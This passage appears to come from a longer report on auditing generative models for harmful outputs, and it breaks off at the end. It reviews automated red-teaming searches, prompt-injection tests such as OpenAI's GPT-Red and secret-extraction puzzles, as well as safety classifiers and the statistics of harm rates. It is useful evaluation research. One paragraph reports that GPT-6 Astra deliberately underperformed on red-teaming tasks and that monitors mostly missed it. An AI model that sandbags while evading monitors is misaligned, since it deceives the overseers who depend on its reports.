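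Variety is hard to measure well. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a generator can satisfy a reward for variety by rewording the same few strategies. Rewarding variety also had mixed results in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). In one comparison, it slightly reduced success on familiar kinds of test but raised it on unfamiliar ones, which is a good tradeoff for an auditor. With other settings, training collapsed, and the researchers could not explain why.

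### Searching for ordinary-looking prompts

The *Adversarial Nibbler* contest relied on people to find harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with a system called ADVPIE.

GPT-4o wrote 30 harmless starting prompts for each of 11 categories of harm, 330 in all. In each round, the target model makes three pictures from a prompt. A small vision-language model, Gemma 3 4B, scores the prompt and the pictures separately and explains its scores. Another small model then rewrites the prompt, guided by the most harmful attempts so far and by whether the latest change helped. The software also favours words from earlier successes, but gives less weight to words it has used often, to keep the prompts varied. Neither small model is trained during this process.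 The main experiment ran for 20 rounds.

Ma and colleagues tested two ordinary open models, two older ones trained to avoid harmful pictures, and one commercial service. They counted successes with three automatic judges. An attempt succeeded if the prompt passed a text filter and the judge classified at least one of the three pictures as harmful. Three people also reviewed a sample of 220 prompt-picture pairs for each open model. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

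| Target model | Gemma | LLaVA Guard | Google SafeSearch | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.5 | 24.7 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.5 | 23.6 | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8 | 45.4 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7 | 49.6 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| Stable Diffusion API | 50.5 | 38.0 | 1.2 | not tested |

These rates depend more on the judge than on the model. SafeSearch gives low rates because it checks for only a few categories, mainly adult content and violence. The gap between Gemma and the human reviewers is more worrying, since Gemma's rate for FLUX is more than five times theirs. Gemma also rates the two safety-trained models as far safer than the other two, while the human reviewers saw little difference.

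Part of the gap exists because the reviewers had to agree that the prompt looked harmless to a person, which is a stricter test than passing a filter. Some prompts printed in the paper describe injuries openly, so reviewers may have rejected the prompts rather than the pictures. They also judged single prompt-picture pairs, whereas the automatic count needed only one harmful picture out of three.

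The claim that ADVPIE searches better than earlier methods is better supported. When a majority of human raters decided what counted as a success, ADVPIE outperformed three other methods on all four open models. On FLUX, for example, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 1% to 5.5% for the others.

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, testing with sexual content on one of the safety-trained models. The full system succeeded 37.7% of the time, as judged by Gemma. The rate fell to 27.3% without any structured feedback, and to 21.8% when they removed only the guidance based on past scores. Written criticism without examples of success was worse than no structured feedback, apparently because the rewritten prompts became either useless or too explicit.

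A search like this needs modest computing power for one model but a great deal for a repository. Each round takes about 20 seconds, not counting the time to generate the pictures. Running 330 starting prompts one after another for 20 rounds each takes about 37 hours for one model on a machine with four graphics processors. A site that received 1,000 adapters a day would need more than 1,500 such machines. Testing each adapter would also produce nearly 20,000 pictures.

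Hidden triggers are also hard to find by generating variants of prompts. The search improves by building on partial success, but a model with an unusual trigger word may produce nothing harmful until the prompt contains that exact word. In that case, the scores don't rise as the prompts get closer to the trigger.

The generator may also refuse the task or deliberately do it badly. Ma and colleagues used a small open model partly because the strongest commercial models refused. Refusals are easy to notice, but deliberate underperformance can be hard to detect. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed without disclosing it and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. If a search finds few failures, the auditor therefore has to rule out deliberate underperformance by the generator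 before concluding that the target is safe.

### Why search results are hard to compare

Researchers often report a search's attack success rate, the share of attempts the judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless because the numbers measure different things. They liken this to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

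The number of tries is a common culprit. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model fails on 2% of attempts, an auditor who tries each harmful request once would report a failure rate of 2%. An auditor who tries each request 50 times, and counts it as a failure if any attempt produces harmful output, would report about 64%. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who saw only the percentages might think they described very different models.

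The starting prompts, the judge and the definition of harm can differ in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to define what they want to measure before they start, including which harmful requests matter and what counts as success.

An auditor can make searches more comparable by giving each model the same generator, judge, starting prompts and number of queries. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) follows part of this advice by fixing the number of queries. It counts the distinct, confirmed failures and the categories of harm they cover. Even with these controls, the result partly reflects how well the generator suits each target.

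Another option is to collect the successful prompts from several searches and run them unchanged on every model. This produces a new fixed set, but it is biased against the models used in the searches, so a model that was not used will tend to look safer than it is.

### People compared with software

The largest comparison of manual and automated red-teaming is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles that involved text models. The puzzles came from Crucible, a free website of security puzzles run by the company Dreadnode. In a typical puzzle, the player tries to make a model reveal a secret string.

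The main result is that users eventually solved 69.5% of the puzzles they worked on with automation and 47.6% of those they worked on manually. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. The automated group includes people who combined scripts with manual attempts. They solved 63.1% of their puzzles, and those who used only automation solved 76.9%.

When people working by hand succeeded, they were often faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. Elsewhere the paper gives the advantage as 5.2 times, which doesn't match these medians. The comparison also overstates the speed advantage of working by hand. Someone who solves a puzzle in two minutes never needs to write a script, so the easiest solutions all count as manual.

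The success rates also have a bigger selection problem. Automation was rare. Mulla and colleagues put it at 5.2%, sometimes of users and sometimes of attacks. The figure best fits the share of user-puzzle pairs in which the user automated at least part of the puzzle, which was 347 out of about 6,600. People who write a script are probably more skilled and more determined than those who try a few prompts and leave.

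The researchers' method of sorting the data makes this worse. They had no record of who used a script, so they inferred it from behaviour. Their initial rules labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests and manual if it had 10 or fewer. They later used model judges to examine less obvious sessions, but persistence still helped determine how a session was labelled. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.

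Comparing people on the same puzzle partly controls for difficulty. Automation had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 puzzles, though in some of them only a handful of users had automated anything. This is reasonable evidence that making many attempts helps, but not that a script would beat an equally skilled and patient person.

The puzzles also don't closely resemble an audit for harmful outputs. The website can check with certainty whether a player has obtained the secret string, but deciding whether a picture is hateful takes judgement, so a script has a much less reliable signal.

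OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal model that the company trained to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while defending models earned rewards for resisting them and completing their original tasks. In one test, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The test involved indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent do something its user never requested. OpenAI recreated scenarios from an earlier public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. The percentages are the share of scenarios in which each side found a working attack. They do not measure harmful images or text. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts each side had, and a difference in that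 number could explain part of the gap.

So the result supports using automated search for one kind of security test, against a model that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI later used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That shows strong resistance to GPT-Red's attacks, but a different attacker might do better. OpenAI still uses human and outside red-teamers. It keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use it, so hosting platforms can't use it either.

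People and software also tend to find different failures. In the study by Perez and colleagues, 36% of the questions written by human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% from the trained generators and 2.3% from the untrained one. The software was therefore better at finding polite questions that drew offensive replies. But a generator is unlikely to produce questions about the local symbols and food rules that students in Ghana, Nigeria and India noticed, and a judge that can't recognize those problems wouldn't count such questions as successes.

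### When the search fools the judge

A generator is rewarded when the judge labels an output harmful, whether or not the output is actually harmful, so the search is likely to drift towards any mistakes the judge makes.

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example from automated testing of a text model. The software reported many successes, but most turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase from the prompt. The scoring program had simply matched the phrase. Such mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. If $\pi$ is now the share of attempts that truly succeed, $\eta$ the judge's sensitivity and $\phi$ its false positive rate, then the share of reported successes that are real is

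$$\frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta+(1-\pi)\phi}$$

The paper estimates that simple phrase-matching programs have a sensitivity of about 0.9 and a false positive rate of about 0.3. If 5% of attempts truly succeed, only about 14% of the reported successes are real.

That calculation assumes that the prompts stay the same, but a search moves them towards whatever scores well. Suppose prompt A produces real harm 20% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those cases and makes no other mistakes on A's outputs. A's average score is 0.18. Prompt B always produces a polite refusal, but the judge wrongly flags 30% of these, so B's average score is 0.30. The search will abandon A in favour of B and report a 30% success rate, even though B never produces anything harmful. A variety term won't prevent this, because the search can find many different outputs that the judge wrongly flags.

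Better judges also count some failed attacks as successes. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) checked samples of two judges' verdicts on attacks against AI agents. The judges agreed with people 94% and 98% of the time, and every disagreement was a failed attack that the judge had counted as a success.

ADVPIE could have the same problem, because Gemma both guides its search and reports its highest success rates. LLaVA Guard, which played no part in the search, provides a partial check. The success rates it gives ADVPIE average about 9 points below Gemma's across the four open models. The gap is about the same for ART, a rival method that the researchers ran with its own models, so there is little sign that ADVPIE exploited faults specific to Gemma. It may still have exploited mistakes that both judges make, which would be consistent with the much lower human figures.

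An auditor can reduce the risk by guiding the search with one judge, measuring the results with another and having people check the reported successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. But such checks can only remove false successes. If the judge scores a harmful output as harmless, the generator gets no reward for it, and reviewers don't see it among the reported successes. Perez and colleagues considered these misses worse than false alarms and suggested lowering the score at which a classifier flags an output. This catches more harmful outputs but gives people more harmless ones to review.

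## Labelling outputs with classifiers and model judges

An audit that produces thousands of outputs needs software to label most of them, and the choice of software can greatly change the result. For example, ADVPIE's success rate against FLUX ranged from about 1% to 59% depending on the judge. Auditors can choose from four main kinds of automatic labeller, which work differently and miss different things.

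### How each kind reaches a label

Hash matching checks a picture against a list of known harmful ones. A program reduces the listed pictures and the picture under test to hashes, short strings of digits that serve as fingerprints. With a cryptographic hash, changing one pixel changes the whole string, so the method finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so software can also find near-copies by counting the digits that differ. Organisations can share hashes without sharing the pictures, which makes the method useful against CSAM. In an audit, hash matching can show that a model has reproduced a known picture, but it can't identify new harmful pictures because they aren't on any list.

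A trained image classifier can flag new pictures. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, examined three that researchers had used to filter training data or generated images. One is a neural network that scores a picture for each of five categories and flags it if the score for pornography exceeds 0.7. Another begins with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into embeddings that software can compare. It passes the picture's embedding to a small network that learned from about 242,000 examples. The last one uses CLIP without any further training. It compares the picture's embedding $u$ with the stored embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$ of 17 concepts, and flags the picture if any of them is similar enough:

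$$\max_i \frac{u \cdot c_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert} > \tau$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The 17 concepts are secret. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with this classifier as its safety filter, which replaced flagged pictures with black ones.

All three classifiers classify the image without taking the prompt into account. They are also limited to the categories they were built for, so a classifier trained to recognise pornography has no label for a racist caricature.

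For text, many current classifiers are language models fine-tuned to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. They vary greatly in size. The eleven multilingual classifiers tested in *BabelSafe* (2026) include a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. Such classifiers can pick up meaning that a list of forbidden words would miss, but they apply the definition of harm in their training data, which may differ from the auditor's.

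To use a model judge, the auditor gives a general model the written criteria, usually with the prompt and the output, and asks for a label or a score. To change the definition of harm, the auditor only has to rewrite the criteria. However, the judge may refuse the task. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models to score 582 pictures for sexual content. GPT-4.1 refused 242 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261. Kimi K2.5 matched the human labels best, but it scored only 40 pictures. If software records refusals as "not harmful", the measured harm rate will be too low, especially for the worst material.

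### What moderation tools miss in generated pictures

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested image generators and moderation tools together. They used an open language model to turn captions from news photographs into unsafe prompts in five categories. Five open image models generated pictures from both the unsafe prompts and the original captions, with external safety filters switched off. Three were standard models, namely Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 Dev. Two were community fine-tunes, one of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one of SDXL, whose makers advertised that they could produce adult content.

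Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 pictures, 250 for each category and 250 for the original captions. Each picture received at least four ratings on a scale of none, mild, moderate and extreme, and the researchers counted anything mild or above as harmful. They then ran three moderation tools on the same pictures: OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma.

| Category | Prompts that gave a harmful picture | Caught by OpenAI | Caught by Rekognition | Caught by ShieldGemma |
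|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 68.6% | 63.4% | 37.2% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 30.4% | 70.7% | 20.1% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 56.0% |
| Stereotypes | 43.6% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 14.9% | 64.9% | 58.5% |

The first column of percentages covers the 250 pictures made from each category's prompts. By comparison, fewer than 4% of the pictures from the original captions were harmful in any one category. The other columns give each tool's sensitivity across all the pictures in the sample that people considered harmful in that category. Even the best tool missed 31% of the gore and 29% of the sexual pictures.

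Some of the higher figures come with many false alarms. For self-harm, precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) was only 17.5% for Rekognition and 9.4% for ShieldGemma, so most of what they flagged as self-harm was something else. OpenAI's tool had a precision of at least 93% for gore, sexual content and self-harm. An auditor could trust its flags in those categories but could not assume that the items it left unflagged were harmless.

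OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no category for stereotypes or hate speech in pictures, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used each tool's highest score in any category to test whether it detected stereotypes. A bloody picture with no stereotype then counts as a false alarm, which helps explain why AUROC for stereotypes was slightly below 0.5 for all three tools. This is stronger evidence that the tools don't cover stereotypes than that they are bad at recognising them, but in either case an auditor can't rely on them to find stereotypes.

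A picture may also show a different category of harm from the one in its prompt. Self-harm prompts produced violent pictures 71.9% of the time, about twice as often as they produced pictures of self-harm. An auditor who checked only for the requested harm would miss many of the violent pictures.

### Community fine-tunes and standard models

Human ratings and automatic flags differed on which models were worst. On the sexual prompts, people found harm in 66% of pictures from FLUX, 36% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 32% from SDXL, all standard models, and in 54% and 50% of those from the two fine-tunes. When the researchers ran OpenAI's tool on the full set of pictures, it flagged 45.8% and 32.6% for the fine-tunes but only about 10% for each standard model.

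Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that community fine-tunes are especially likely to make sexual pictures, but their human ratings support this only weakly. One possible explanation for this mismatch is that FLUX made more pictures that were suggestive without being explicit, which people would count as mildly harmful and the tool would not flag. Chance may also play a part, since each human percentage is based on 50 pictures, and FLUX and the worse fine-tune differ by only six pictures.

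For a platform, the more useful comparison is between a fine-tune and its own base model. People found sexual content in 50% of pictures from the SDXL fine-tune and 32% of those from SDXL, and the tool also flagged more of the fine-tune's pictures. Hate speech showed no such pattern, with rates of 70% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 62% for FLUX, but only 32% and 36% for the fine-tunes.

A tool can also rank models in the wrong order even when its flags are reliable. People found gore in 84% of pictures from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tune and 74% of those from SDXL, but OpenAI's tool flagged 19.6% and 57.6%, so it must have caught a much smaller share of the gore from the fine-tune than from SDXL. Rekognition ranked all five models in the same order as people did, although its overall sensitivity to gore was slightly lower. An auditor comparing models therefore has to check that a labeller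 works about equally well on each one.

### Older image judges and newer ones

The tools above are products for moderating websites. Researchers who test image models have often used free detectors instead, and many published success rates depend on these detectors. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared four of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they gave written criteria for each category. They revised the criteria after finding mistakes in small pilot runs, then kept them fixed. Team members labelled about 1,300 generated pictures as "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit", and counted only the explicit ones as harmful.

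The table gives precision and then sensitivity for pictures of nudity from three commercial services.

| Judge | Leonardo.ai | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with fixed criteria | 87% / 76% | 67% / 70% | 56% / 91% |
| InternVL2 | 70% / 83% | 35% / 79% | 29% / 95% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 70% / 95% | 25% / 11% | 28% / 77% |
| Q16-CLIP | 58% / 87% | 27% / 57% | 22% / 9% |
| NudeNet | 88% / 55% | 67% / 8% | 17% / 5% |

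The older judges did reasonably well on Leonardo.ai. Their precision dropped on the other two services partly because only about a quarter of the pictures there were explicit, compared with more than half on Leonardo.ai. Precision falls as harmful pictures become rarer, even if the judge works as before. This can't explain why NudeNet's sensitivity fell from 55% to 8% and 5%. A likely reason is that strict services already block the pictures a simple detector would catch, leaving harmful ones that it tends to miss.

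The comparison probably overstates Gemini's performance, because the main set of nudity pictures deliberately included more of those that Gemini had scored highly. Harmful pictures that it had scored low are therefore underrepresented. Gemini also did worse outside nudity. On 433 DALL·E 3 pictures involving hate, self-injury, suicide or graphic violence, its precision was 49% and its sensitivity 69%, so about half of the pictures it flagged were not explicit violations according to Kharlapenko and colleagues.

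Another approach is to train a labeller specifically for generated pictures. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, collected 68,000 images, some real and some generated, and had ten people label them. Two people judged each image separately, and a third joined when they disagreed. The researchers used these labels to fine-tune an open vision-language model into a labeller called ImageGuard. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and sensitivity $S$:

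$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

F1 is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high. For example, NudeNet's 67% precision and 8% sensitivity on DALL·E 3 give an F1 of 0.14.

Fine-tuning on the labelled images raised ImageGuard's F1 from 0.551 to 0.840. Changes to its design and training added only 0.02, so most of the improvement came from the data. On the part of the test that covered sexual, violent, hateful and similar pictures, ImageGuard scored 0.779, compared with 0.470 for GPT-4o and 0.429 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap overstates its advantage, because the models also had to name the right category and only ImageGuard had trained on those categories. On three datasets from other researchers, its lead over the best general model was smaller, and on one it was almost zero (0.704 against 0.700).

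Li and colleagues then used ImageGuard to compare image models. On prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, the share of images it labelled safe ranged from 36% to 83%, depending on the model. Gaps that large probably reflect real differences between models. But Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 60.0% and Kandinsky 2.2 scored 59.6%, and ImageGuard's error rate is too high to tell which of the two is safer.

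*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) used a model that can both generate and judge images to label 500 generated images for sexual content, violence, self-harm and shocking content. The model's labels matched human judgement on 78% to 91% of images, depending on the category, compared with 68% to 83% for specialised detectors. The researchers describe this as high consistency. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52 to 0.64 for the model and 0.47 to 0.54 for the detectors, and Ganguli and colleagues called similar values among their own reviewers poor to fair.

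### How accurate text judges are

Results from several recent checks of text judges look better. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled 185 answers in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on whether answers were unsafe with a kappa of 0.86. A program that looked for fixed phrases did much worse, labelling under 1% of the study's answers unsafe and missing most of the unsafe ones.

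When a text judge disagrees with people, it is often stricter. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with people on 98.2% of safe labels in a sample of 152, but labelled significantly more answers unsafe than they did. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge labelled 500 answers from models that respond to spoken requests. It missed only 3 of the 186 answers that people considered unsafe, but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. Its labels give a harm rate of 45.2%, compared with 37.2% from people's labels. The false alarms were mostly reactions to an answer's topic rather than its content.

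*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods and used one judge to pick out the answers that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these answers and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Four other safety judges then labelled a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

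These findings are compatible with the better ones because the samples were so different. Nobody labelled easy cases here, such as the plain refusals that are common in an ordinary sample, so the result is weak evidence about a judge's accuracy on everyday answers. But it matters a great deal for automated red-teaming, where a search collects answers that one judge has already flagged. Using a second judge to confirm those flags may add very little.

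### Category, language and style

Text judges are more consistent on some harms than others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar dangers. Six judges then decided whether each answer was safe. The researchers machine-translated every question and answer into five more languages and asked the judges again.

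A reliable judge should give the same verdict in every language. On a scale similar to kappa, the judges' agreement with themselves across languages ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for the violent and criminal topics and from 0.09 to 0.58 for the other group. The second range leaves out GPT-4o-mini, which was judging answers it had written and gave them all the same verdict. Raw percentages can be misleading because a judge that gives nearly every answer the same label will agree with itself across languages whether or not it can recognise harm. Command-A, for example, repeated its verdict 98.7% of the time but scored 0.09.

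The judges also disagreed about what counts as harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields, while the other judges were far more lenient. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured only consistency, so their results don't show which judge was right. The translations may also have caused some of the changes between languages.

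Wording affects verdicts even within one language. The researchers rewrote each piece of advice in ten ways, such as by making it more formal or putting the conclusion first, and agreement on safety was again low after correcting for chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If an adapter makes a model more apologetic, the model's measured harm rate could therefore change even though the content stays the same.

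Evidence on languages other than English is mixed. The judge that agreed well with a person in English did about as well on Chinese and mixed-language text. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 on one model's answers in ten languages, with about 315 answers in each. In English, GPT-4o labelled 9 answers unsafe and Claude labelled 8. In Korean, the counts were 34 and 49. In Swahili they were close, at 129 and 133, but GPT-4o set aside 94 answers as invalid and Claude set aside 71. People also labelled 300 answers across the ten languages for the study. They found 136 unsafe and GPT-4o found 150, though similar totals can hide disagreement about individual answers.

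*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a text safety classifier, warns that strong English results can hide a sharp drop in other languages if the classifier has seen few examples of them. Those languages may also have more harmful outputs to catch. According to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), several benchmarks have found that language models' own protections often weaken outside English.

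### Where the errors come from

Classifiers can make errors when the pictures they label differ from those they learned from. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that their tools did badly partly because the developers had trained them mainly on photographs. Classifiers developed using generated pictures can likewise do badly on photographs. Li and colleagues tested one such classifier, Multiheaded, which had an F1 of 0.942 on its makers' own data but only 0.175 on a collection of real photographs.

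A classifier may also learn the wrong cue from its training data. Leu and colleagues ran their three classifiers on more than 22,000 ordinary photographs of people, none of which should have been flagged. On the harder of two collections, the classifier with the small trained network flagged 18.5% of the photographs of women and 0.7% of those of men. It relied heavily on faces, especially women's. The classifier built on 17 concepts also flagged doughnuts and sausages, and 9.1% of the photographs of children, many of them babies in nappies. Leu and colleagues didn't test how much harmful content the classifiers missed, and these are older tools, but a bias of this size would make a harmless adapter for portraits of women look much worse than a harmless one for portraits of men.

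A badly chosen cut-off causes a different kind of error. For self-harm, OpenAI's tool had an AUROC of 0.95 but caught only 14.9% of the harmful pictures. It ranked the pictures well, but most of the harmful ones scored below the cut-off of 0.5, so a lower cut-off would have caught many more. For stereotypes, where AUROC was below 0.5, no cut-off would have helped. A small change in the cut-off can have a large effect. On the 582 pictures that Kharlapenko and colleagues used to compare judges, raising Gemini's cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 increased its precision from 70% to 95% but cut its sensitivity from 84% to 39%. The best cut-off for one image generator may not suit another. At 0.7, Gemini's precision was 84% on pictures from Leonardo.ai and 48% on those from Nano Banana Pro.

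An image classifier cannot detect harm that depends on the prompt and the picture together, such as a meal that breaks a religious food rule. Giving a judge the prompt makes detection possible, but it also lets an alarming prompt influence the label of a harmless output. Words inside a picture are also difficult to label. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that generated lettering is often misspelled or distorted, which may be why the tools missed hateful slogans.

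Finally, a vague definition leaves the labeller to decide what counts as harm. In the same study's human ratings, counting mild cases as harmless lowers the harm rate for gore prompts only from 89.2% to 85.2%, but lowers the rate for hate speech prompts from 46.0% to 27.6%. Two labellers could recognise the same things in the same pictures and still report very different rates for hate. Test sets have this problem too. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes some benchmark items as mislabelled, including a request, labelled harmful, to paraphrase a hostile sentence. The researchers had an interest in the correction because it affected their own classifier's score, but it is hard to see whom that request would harm.

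### The yardstick of human agreement

People also disagree about what is harmful, so it is fairer to judge an automatic labeller against the level of agreement between people than to expect it to match every human label. *Dialectics of Alignment* cites earlier research in which the best language models reached a kappa of about 0.80 with people, roughly the level found between people. Kharlapenko and colleagues similarly note that some of Gemini's apparent mistakes on hate were cases their annotators couldn't settle either. Agreement between those annotators was only 0.24 for hate, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity.

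Human disagreement explains the tools' errors better for some categories than others. In the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, agreement between people was 0.85 for both gore and sexual content, so disagreement can't account for a tool missing 30% or more of those pictures. Agreement on stereotypes and hate speech was lower, at 0.62 and 0.61, but still far better than the tools' results.

Human agreement varies between studies, however. Giakoumoglou and colleagues gave their raters a detailed description of each level of harm, and all eight raters had a Greek cultural background. The *RISE* annotators had almost no guidance. Clearer instructions probably explain some of the difference in agreement, and shared background may too. An auditor could raise agreement by hiring similar people, without making the labels any more correct.

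The comparison also has to treat people and software alike. Researchers usually compare a model judge with the majority label of several people, which is more stable than any one person's label. A person would also agree more often with the majority of the others than with another individual. The auditor should therefore have several people label the same sample, then leave out one person at a time and compare both that person and the judge with the majority label of the rest.

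Even a judge that passes this test is not quite equivalent to human reviewers, who make different mistakes from one another. Some of these mistakes cancel out when several people label each output or share the work. A single judge tends to repeat the same mistake on every similar output, so labelling another 100,000 outputs won't reduce the error.

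## Estimating a harm rate for each model

A harm rate is easy to calculate once an auditor has labelled a model's outputs, but it is harder to interpret because it depends on the prompts, the sampling settings, the number of tries per prompt and the definition of harm as well as on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which a new method of attacking a text model succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The new method used 392 tries per request, spread over 49 sampling settings, while the older method used one.

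The choice of prompts can also make a harm rate misleading. Another study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten of them about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in only one case. Seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly fine. A helpful model would therefore get a high "harm rate" in this category.

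### Refusals and harmful outputs

A model can have a low harm rate because it refuses many requests or because the outputs it does produce are harmless. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They tested image models on hateful scenes in which cartoon animals or a toy character stand in for members of a human group. Some requests were written prompts, some asked the model to edit a picture, and some were two-step conversations. The researchers planned 14,250 queries and got 13,124 pictures, of which people labelled 12,584 hateful. If $Q$ is the number of queries, $G$ the number of pictures and $H$ the number of hateful pictures, then

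$$\frac{H}{Q} = \frac{G}{Q} \times \frac{H}{G} = 92.1\% \times 95.9\% = 88.3\%$$

The table gives the same three percentages for some of the models.

| Task | Model | Queries that gave a picture | Pictures that were hateful | Queries that gave a hateful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | GPT Image 2 | 66.6% | 100.0% | 66.6% |
| Written prompt | FLUX.2-dev-Turbo | 96.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% |
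| Written prompt | Qwen-Image-2512 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Editing | GPT Image 2 | 74.7% | 91.1% | 68.0% |
| Editing | FLUX.2-dev | 99.1% | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| Editing | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 100.0% | 87.6% | 87.6% |

GPT Image 2 produced nothing for a third of the written prompts, a far larger share than for any other model, but every picture it made from the rest was hateful. In the editing task, its pictures were hateful more often than FLUX.2-dev's, but its overall rate was lower because it made fewer pictures. The last column is the best guide to how much hateful material a fixed set of requests will produce. The column before it is more useful for someone worried about users who reword a refused request until it works.

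The share of queries without a picture only approximates the refusal rate. Some requests may fail for technical reasons, and when the first step of a conversation failed, the researchers skipped the second and counted both as producing no picture. The share can also depend on the prompt's language. GPT Image 2 made a picture for 77.3% of the written prompts in Chinese and 55.8% of those in English.

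### The margin of error

A harm rate from a few hundred prompts could easily have come out higher or lower with other prompts of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard way to express this. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent tries is harmful, the standard error and the 95% interval are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \hat p \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

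A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time. For 6 harmful outputs in 200 tries, the rate is 3% and the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. The rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.6% to 5.4%, but this formula is unreliable when harmful outputs are few. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) uses the Wilson interval, which works better for small counts and gives 1.4% to 6.4% here.

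With no harmful outputs at all, the simple formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the auditor had proved the model safe. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate $p$ could be without making a clean result very unlikely. The chance of no harmful output in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n independent tries produce nothing harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 harmless tries and 0.1% after 3,000. The rule also assumes that the labeller misses nothing. If the labeller catches only half of the harmful outputs, 300 tries without a flag give an upper bound of about 2%.

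### Repeated tries of one prompt

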